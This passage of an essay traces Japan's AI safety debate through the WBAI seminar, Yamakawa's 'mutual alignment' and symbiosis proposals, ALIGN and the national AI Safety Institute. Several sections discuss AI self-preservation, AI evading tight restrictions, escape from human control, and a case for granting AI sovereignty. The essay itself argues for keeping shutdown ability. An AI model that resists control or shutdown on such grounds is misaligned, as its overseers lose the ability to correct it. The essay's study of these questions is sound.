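Yamakawa also warned that AI would widen the gap between people who profit from it and people who do not, and that the resulting discontent could lead to war. Making AGI a public good would help with that, so openness reduces one of the risks Yamakawa described and increases another. The interview does not explain how to weigh them. Choosing openness is fairly easy for now, because a map of hippocampal circuits poses no threat, but it would become hard if the project succeeded. The phrase "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and a working AGI would be a good candidate for one.

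### From control to mutual alignment

In 2017 Yamakawa still expected people to steer the ecosystem, but by 2024 was planning for a world in which they could not. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* sets out the premise of "superintelligence arrival realism", which is that a superintelligence beyond human control is highly probable because the technology is becoming feasible and development is difficult to stop.

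If humans are going to lose control of a superintelligence, its values matter a great deal. Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, asked whether it might value all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it. One obstacle is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make an AI kind. Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024), in *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, therefore looked for ways to make a superintelligence more likely to form its own benevolent ethic after leaving human control.

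Yamakawa connected this work to the brain in a one-page symposium paper, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (2024). The paper argued that most research on alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals agree with what people intend, treats superintelligence as a mere tool to control, and that this approach has limits. Future AIs may act to preserve themselves, and may "feel" pain or discomfort in the sense of responding to their circumstances. Yamakawa thought that consistency would then require people to recognise them as a new species with sovereignty and dignity. The paper proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligent AI adjust to each other while respecting each other's standing.

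Human-brain-like AGI would act as a bridge between the two sides. It could think at close to the speed of a superintelligence, and people could interpret it because its computations would correspond to activity in the brain. Yamakawa gave five examples of its roles:

- **Explainer:** simulating human thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand them.
- **Messenger:** explaining to people how those superintelligences think and what they have decided.
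- **Preserver:** carrying on human culture, helped by human-like values and a virtual body.
- **Successor:** living on as humanity's descendant, with humanity's support.
- **Advocate:** arguing among superintelligences for people's survival and welfare.

This gave WBAI a purpose even if someone else built AGI first. Yamakawa wanted people to be ready to convert that AGI into a brain-like form, and WBAI planned to publish the design information as early as possible. But nobody yet knows how to do this. In the November slides *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, Taniguchi (2025) was still asking how to map large language models to the brain and whether people could make them more like it.

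The paper also combines a moral argument with a practical one. An AI that can suffer may deserve consideration and still be dangerous, and recognising its dignity would not by itself make it respect human dignity. Using brain-like AGI as a bridge has a similar weakness. People would have to trust it to represent them honestly, and the doubts about human-like values apply to it as much as to any other brain-like system.

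### The alliance proposal

Yamakawa's next proposal, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), covered politics as well as technology. It introduced the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. Yamakawa reasoned that human efforts would be futile if this were impossible. That may be a reason to work for the outcome, but it is not evidence that the outcome is likely. The reasoning is also hasty, because people would have more reason to restrict, delay or decline to build AI if it could never become benevolent by itself.

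A longer English version, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision*, states that the hypothesis is unproven. It also points out that people could die out before any convergence happened, so its two priorities are to make convergence happen sooner and to help people survive until then.

The proposal seeks convergence by having AIs work out cooperative rules through dealing with each other and their environment. To support survival, it keeps alignment and monitoring, and adds diplomacy to prevent wars that might give an AI reason to abandon its human partners. Very tight restrictions could give an AI a rational motive to evade them, but loose ones could let rogue AIs multiply. Some safeguards, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would therefore be non-negotiable, while the AI's higher-level ethics would have more freedom to develop. A system of "gates" would widen or narrow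 each AI's permissions based on continuous audits, and kill switches would be available.

An international organisation would run all this, with selected AIs as special advisers. Advanced AIs would have to trust it more than they trust any other human body. It would also have to persuade governments and large technology companies to accept its audits, which might be harder than earning the AIs' trust.

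The gates are hard to reconcile with WBAI's openness, because an auditor can limit an AI's permissions only while whoever is running the AI accepts the audit.

In June 2025 Yamakawa turned the general idea into a public campaign. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* asks people to sign a statement that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live together and protect each other's well-being. At a Tokyo meeting that July for people who were interested but had not signed, Yamakawa described a gradual move from human-led to shared and finally AI-led governance, whereas in 2017 the people in Yamakawa's ecosystem still chose its direction.

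A questioner asked what humans could offer AIs in return. Yamakawa answered that biological societies had built up robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could learn from them, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. His answer is close to Ichisugi's point about the fragility of artificial things, but an AI could learn this from biological societies and then no longer need them.

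The AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara told the same meeting that AI could be both a tool and a partner. Professional shogi players use programs that beat them to improve their own play, and the programs learn from human games. The example is encouraging, though a shogi program cannot control whether its owner switches it off. The panel also discussed why more people had not signed. Some expected AI to overtake humanity too quickly for coexistence to be realistic, and some worked for AI companies whose official position was that AI is a tool.

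### The case for keeping control

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the manifesto, argued that people would have to solve alignment or control before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence. A treaty between humans and a far stronger party holds only as long as the stronger party is willing to keep it. Alignment research aims to produce that willingness, so mutual alignment seems to require ordinary alignment first.

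Another commenter replied that the manifesto implied more spending on alignment and control, that coexistence need not be equal, and that people should prepare for the possibility that control fails. This position is sensible but more modest than the manifesto's announcement, which looks forward to humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms".

Keeping control of a benevolent AI is also an easier mistake to correct than granting sovereignty to a hostile one. People can relax their control later, though they may have wronged the AI in the meantime, but they may get no chance to take sovereignty back. This is a powerful reason to keep the ability to shut AI down while benevolent convergence remains unproven.

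Yamakawa would answer that nobody can keep it for ever, but that depends on what people build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires all three of intelligence, goals and the means to act. A highly intelligent AI could therefore be safe if its designers gave it no goals and few ways to act on the world. The paper concedes that agency might still appear unexpectedly.

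This plan conflicts with one of WBAI's reasons for imitating the brain. Its announcement of the second hackathon, also on Hatena Bookmark, named as a benefit a high degree of autonomy, meaning an unbroken cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. That autonomy is an advantage in a household robot, but it would give a superintelligence much of what the Scientist AI is meant to leave out.

A practical weakness of the Scientist AI is that companies already sell AI agents and one cautious developer cannot stop the rest. Yamakawa's work is most persuasive as a plan for that situation, in which some AI escapes control despite everyone's efforts, but much less so as a reason to expect partnership to substitute for control while people still have a choice.

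### Work since late 2025

The organisers also returned to the technical side of safety in *Invitation to Submit* (Yamakawa, Taniguchi and Nakashima, 2025), which called for papers for a special session, "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI", at ICONIP that November. The call covered brain-inspired designs, interpreting the inner workings of AI, ethical alignment, and using brain imaging and cognitive models to understand AI systems. These topics were closer to WBAI's expertise than treaties with superintelligence, and easier to test. It is unclear which papers the session included. Akira Taniguchi, one of the session's organisers, also spoke at the conference's Whole Brain Architecture workshop, but about robots rather than safety.

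Yamakawa's campaign gained a permanent base on 1 January 2026, when the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese organisation, set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter with Yamakawa as chair. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) described the chapter as building on the alliance proposal and invited researchers working on machine ethics and on "AI immune systems", in which AIs monitor and restrain rogue AIs. The chapter had not yet settled its mission. Two months later, the JSAI journal published Yamakawa and Tawatsuji's article on the enduring value of brain-like AGI. Its subtitle, "Experiential Understanding and Partial Knowability", describes something less than the full understanding that would make a brain-like AI easy to trust.

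## How far the seminar shaped Japan's debate on AI safety

The evidence suggests that the seminar was a lecture series about neuroscience and building AGI, and that Japan's debate on AI safety grew through other people and bodies. There is less evidence that the seminar gave the country an early public place to take AGI, and therefore its dangers, seriously. However, two of its organisers, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi, later became leading figures in the small Japanese discussion of AI that escapes human control.

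### An early start on a different subject

The seminar started early, in December 2013. According to *人工知能と倫理* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), JSAI set up its ethics committee in 2014, a communications ministry group began similar discussions in 2015, and the Cabinet Office started its own in May 2016.

The seminar's early meetings were about brain science and machine learning. The 2014 meetings covered much about the hippocampus and very little about how to keep an AGI under control. Only Yamakawa's slides on the singularity and the event planned for March 2020 departed from these subjects.

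At the 37th meeting, in 2023, Ichisugi listed what had changed in ten years, including that people had almost stopped arguing that AGI was impossible. This matters for safety because people who think AGI is impossible have little reason to worry about its risks. The seminar may have helped a little, but Ichisugi did not credit it, and progress in AI is a much more obvious cause. He did not mention safety in the rest of the list.

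### The AI society's ethics committee and AGI group

The ethics committee looks at first like the seminar's offspring. Yutaka Matsuo, one of the seminar's three founders, was its chair, and it began within about a year of the first lecture. (Yamakawa once dated it to May 2015, but Matsuo (2017), in a statement for the committee, gave 2014.)

In slides from June 2016, however, the committee gave different reasons: a public boom in AI and a fear that people outside the field would rush out something like "three laws of AI" without careful thought. Its mission was to clarify the good and bad effects of AI on society and discuss them publicly. Of the nine members named in the slides, only Matsuo was a founder of the seminar.

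Yamakawa joined the committee's public debates. The first, at JSAI's annual conference in Hakodate on 1 June 2015, filled the lecture hall. JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) reports the panel's answers to three questions, about jobs, regulation and the committee's priorities. Yamakawa favoured some regulation of how people use AI. On priorities, Yamakawa focused on AI's benefits more than its risks, and wanted to consider how AI could help the scientific progress that humanity needs to survive.

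Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics was the panel's clearest sceptic about advanced AI. Takeda did not expect AI to design itself for about twenty years. Until then, Takeda argued, every AI would have a human designer, so the committee should concentrate on the ethics of designers. The forecast looks too cautious in 2026, but the conclusion was sensible. Takeda also warned that artificial things might do harm because they have not been through natural selection.

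The committee's ethical guidelines of February 2017 largely followed this line. At another public debate that May, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo compared them with other recent documents and found that they dealt mainly with the responsibilities of researchers, according to JSAI's *公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2017). The exception was the ninth and last article, under which AI itself should follow the same ethics. That article makes sense only if AI might become more than a tool. It would have suited Yamakawa, who singled it out in the Future of Life Institute interview. But Yamakawa was not on the 2016 member list, and there is no sign that the article was Yamakawa's idea. The evidence shows only that the seminar and the committee had people in common.

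JSAI's research group on AGI is more closely connected to the seminar. It started in 2015, the same year as WBAI. Yamakawa chairs it, Naoya Arakawa of WBAI is one of its secretaries, and Takahashi has been an expert member. The seminar probably helped to create the group, if only by showing that AGI research had an audience, though no direct account of the decision confirms this. But the group's purpose is to promote AGI research, so it is better evidence of the seminar's influence on AGI research than on the safety debate.

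### The Asilomar principles in Japanese

In 2017 WBAI helped translate the Asilomar AI Principles, an important text on AI risk, into Japanese. The Future of Life Institute had published the 23 short statements on research, ethics and long-term issues early that year. WBAI said in an announcement excerpted on Hatena Bookmark that the institute was already working on a translation. WBAI assisted, along with Ayako Fukui and others at Araya, a Japanese neuroscience and AI company.

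This is the only one of the links in which WBAI itself, and not just its members, clearly contributed to the safety debate, and the contribution was modest. The institute had written the principles and begun the translation, and WBAI said the principles had greatly influenced its ideals. The ideas were coming into the seminar's circle from abroad.

The principles reached Japan through JSAI as well as WBAI. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute presented them by video at JSAI's debate in May 2017. About half the audience came from outside the society.

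### The AI Alignment Network

The strongest link between the seminar and the safety debate is ALIGN, a non-profit for alignment research. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) set ALIGN the goal of making alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within a year and a half. The slides for this talk date ALIGN's founding to September 2024, but Takahashi presented them in June 2024 and the talk's abstract gives 2023, so the correct date is probably September 2023.

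Takahashi chairs ALIGN, and Yamakawa is one of its directors. Takahashi had been vice-chair of WBAI and had planned the seminar's fourth meeting. Both stayed with WBAI when they joined ALIGN. In 2024, Takahashi still listed both organisations as affiliations, and Yamakawa was still WBAI's chair.

Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya and a co-founder of ALIGN, came to alignment by another route. In March 2023 Araya and the AI safety company Conjecture held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. It had 65 participants, 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the organisers' account, reports that people in Japan discussed AI safety but that alignment ideas had received "very little attention". Participants then set up an online discussion group, which soon had nearly 150 members, and some began translating texts on alignment. Araya hired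 at least one researcher to work on the subject full-time.

ALIGN appeared the same year, and a conference on alignment is more likely to have prompted it than the seminar's lectures on the cortex. The seminar's contribution was probably that Yamakawa and Takahashi had by then worked together for nearly a decade and knew many of the people who might be interested.

By mid-2024 about 100 people were active in ALIGN's online workspace. ALIGN ran webinars and study groups, including one on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers. It held a contest with JSAI for scenarios about superintelligence, and announced what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Takahashi defined alignment broadly, to include a harmonious society of people, present-day AIs and future AGIs. This is close to the ecosystem Yamakawa described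 in 2017, so one idea from the seminar's circle did reach ALIGN.

Its technical research includes work by Yusuke Hayashi, another director, on how language models discover structure in their training data. Hayashi and Takahashi also wrote a paper on why a theoretical "universal" AI would tend to expand its control over the future, and Hayashi presented it to the reading group AI Safety Tokyo.

Yamakawa has found allies well beyond the people who run the seminar. The council of ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter has 13 members besides Yamakawa, from fields including legal philosophy, phenomenology, the sociology of risk, and robotics. Only Yamakawa lists WBAI as an affiliation on the chapter's website.

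### The Yokohama forum

On 30 June 2024, researchers who feared catastrophe from AI and Japanese officials spoke at the same open forum in Yokohama. The forum was free to the public and took place alongside a large international conference on computational intelligence. *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), a page from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives the programme. Yoshua Bengio spoke online about catastrophic risks and the governance of AGI projects, and Stuart Russell about building AI that is provably beneficial. Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry and Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, spoke in the afternoon.

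Takahashi and Kanai were two of the eight organisers. A third, Kenji Doya, had been an adviser to WBAI. The other five included Satoshi Kurihara, then president of JSAI, and Ema. Yamakawa was neither an organiser nor a speaker. The organisers said they held the forum because of growing concern about AI's dangers and the urgent need to regulate it. Such concern was common around the world by 2024. People in the seminar's circle helped organise the forum, but there is no evidence that the seminar caused it.

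Ten years after the first lecture, Takahashi, one of the seminar's organisers, said that Japan had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks and had few alignment researchers. Takahashi thought the safety debate had hardly begun, which counts against the view that the seminar started it.

### Routes without WBAI

Many people in Japan came to AI safety without help from WBAI. AI Safety Tokyo, a separate group that began in January 2023, meets weekly to discuss safety research. It also calls itself a 勉強会 (study group), the same word used in the seminar's name.

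The government also had its own work on AI rules. Iida traced Japan's international work in this area to 2016, when the country held the G7 presidency and proposed talks on AI principles. In 2023 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. Three University of Tokyo bodies and the Japan Deep Learning Association organised a meeting in Tokyo in November 2025 to discuss lessons from the process, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026).

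Japan's AI Safety Institute followed in 2024. Its head, Murakami, had worked at IBM and then at the insurer Sompo Japan (Murakami 2025, *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*). Murakami argued at Yokohama that AI was changing too quickly for hard regulation. The institute would write guidelines instead, and develop methods for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its related organisations include RIKEN and AIST, where Takahashi and Ichisugi worked, but both are large national laboratories, so the overlap is little evidence of a link to the seminar.

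Takahashi is the best example of someone from WBAI influencing policy directly. Takahashi took part as an expert in the communications ministry's work on its 2017 draft guidelines for AI research. In March 2025 Takahashi was on the ministry's council on AI and society, with ALIGN listed among Takahashi's affiliations. The ministry's list for August 2026 no longer shows Takahashi where the name would fall alphabetically, but it does include Matsuo.

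### Why Japan is quiet about existential risk

In a comment on the LessWrong forum question *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, Yamakawa tried to explain why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk. Yamakawa blamed comfort with AI as a companion, reluctance to dissent, a preference for concrete cases over abstract argument, doubts about whether AGI is feasible, difficulty imagining such a large disaster, and the language barrier. Yamakawa cited no surveys, so the list is best read as informed opinion, and some items have more support than others.

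The language barrier is the explanation with the most evidence. The organisers of the 2023 conference found that differences in language and concepts made alignment hard for some participants to follow. ALIGN's introductory course in Japanese came only in 2024. In a LessWrong discussion, one respondent apologised for a late reply and explained that it had gone through a translation program.

The evidence that people in Japan are at ease with AI is mostly cultural. Yamakawa thought that polytheism and friendly robots in anime had made people optimistic, and had told the Future of Life Institute much the same in 2017, citing Astro Boy and Doraemon. A commenter on the conference report added that many Astro Boy stories are about civil rights for robots and show little fear of rogue machines. This is better evidence of what comics contain than of what people believe, and the survey after the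 2023 conference points slightly the other way. Most respondents said they felt urgency and concern about alignment, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned more about it. Some respondents were foreigners, and people who spend a weekend on alignment are not typical of the public, but a lack of exposure to the subject may explain the optimism as much as culture does.

Yamakawa gives no evidence for the claim about dissent, which refers to *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what superiors want and acting on it. The Hakodate panelists disagreed about regulation in front of a full hall, but professors arguing with each other is different from employees disagreeing with a boss.

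Yamakawa's observation about the preference for concrete cases came at least partly from the earlier discussion, which Yamakawa drew on for the list. A lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years had suggested there, as a hunch, that telling Japanese audiences about a small chance of one very specific catastrophe would not persuade them, but that telling them about a high chance of social disruption might. Another commenter thought practical arguments should do well in a country famous for avoiding risk.

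Takeda's 2015 forecast is an example of doubt about AGI, but Ichisugi thought outright denial that AGI was possible had almost disappeared by 2023. Both can be true, since people can accept that AGI is possible and still expect it to be far off.

A simpler explanation comes from within ALIGN. Hayashi (2025), in *AIアライメントの新たな地平*, argued that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI give alignment serious attention. Japan cannot build AGI by itself, so it concentrates on governance at home and on learning about the best models from the United States. This explains why the government has been so active on rules while alignment research stayed small. It does not explain why safety organisations were multiplying in Canada, as Takahashi reported, since Canada is not one of the main places where companies are racing to build AGI. The English language and a few prominent researchers,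 such as Bengio, probably matter there.

### The debate in 2026

Much of Japan's official safety work is now about testing AI, which one can support without believing that AGI is near. In July 2026 the institute had teams for strategy, for evaluation and research, and for security (Japan AISI, 2026). One of its projects is to build benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of Japanese generative AI. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, traced the project to a symposium in the summer of 2025 at which developers and researchers agreed that they needed tests designed by the whole community. Sekine argued that companies find it difficult to judge their own models and may be dishonest when they do. About 60 people came to the first meeting that autumn, and the institute took on the project in the 2026 financial year.

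The institute and the Cabinet Office have also announced a forum in Hiroshima for large technology companies, start-ups and safety bodies from several countries. Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* describes the aim as working out how to proceed on AI safety and security.

The seminar's circle still spends most of its time on how to build AGI, though it pays more attention to safety than it used to. At the 32nd meeting of JSAI's AGI research group in March 2026, two of the seven talks were about safety or society (JSAI SIG-AGI, 2026). Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed the tension between making language models follow human norms and making them truthful. Yoshinori Okamoto, from a law firm, spoke about societies of AI agents and the certification of AGI. Okamoto had earlier proposed, with Yamakawa and Hayashi, research on how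 people could live with superintelligence. The other five talks included one on an AI that coaches people for job interviews and one by Ichisugi and colleagues on a programming language for program synthesis, which is part of Ichisugi's plan for a brain-like AGI.
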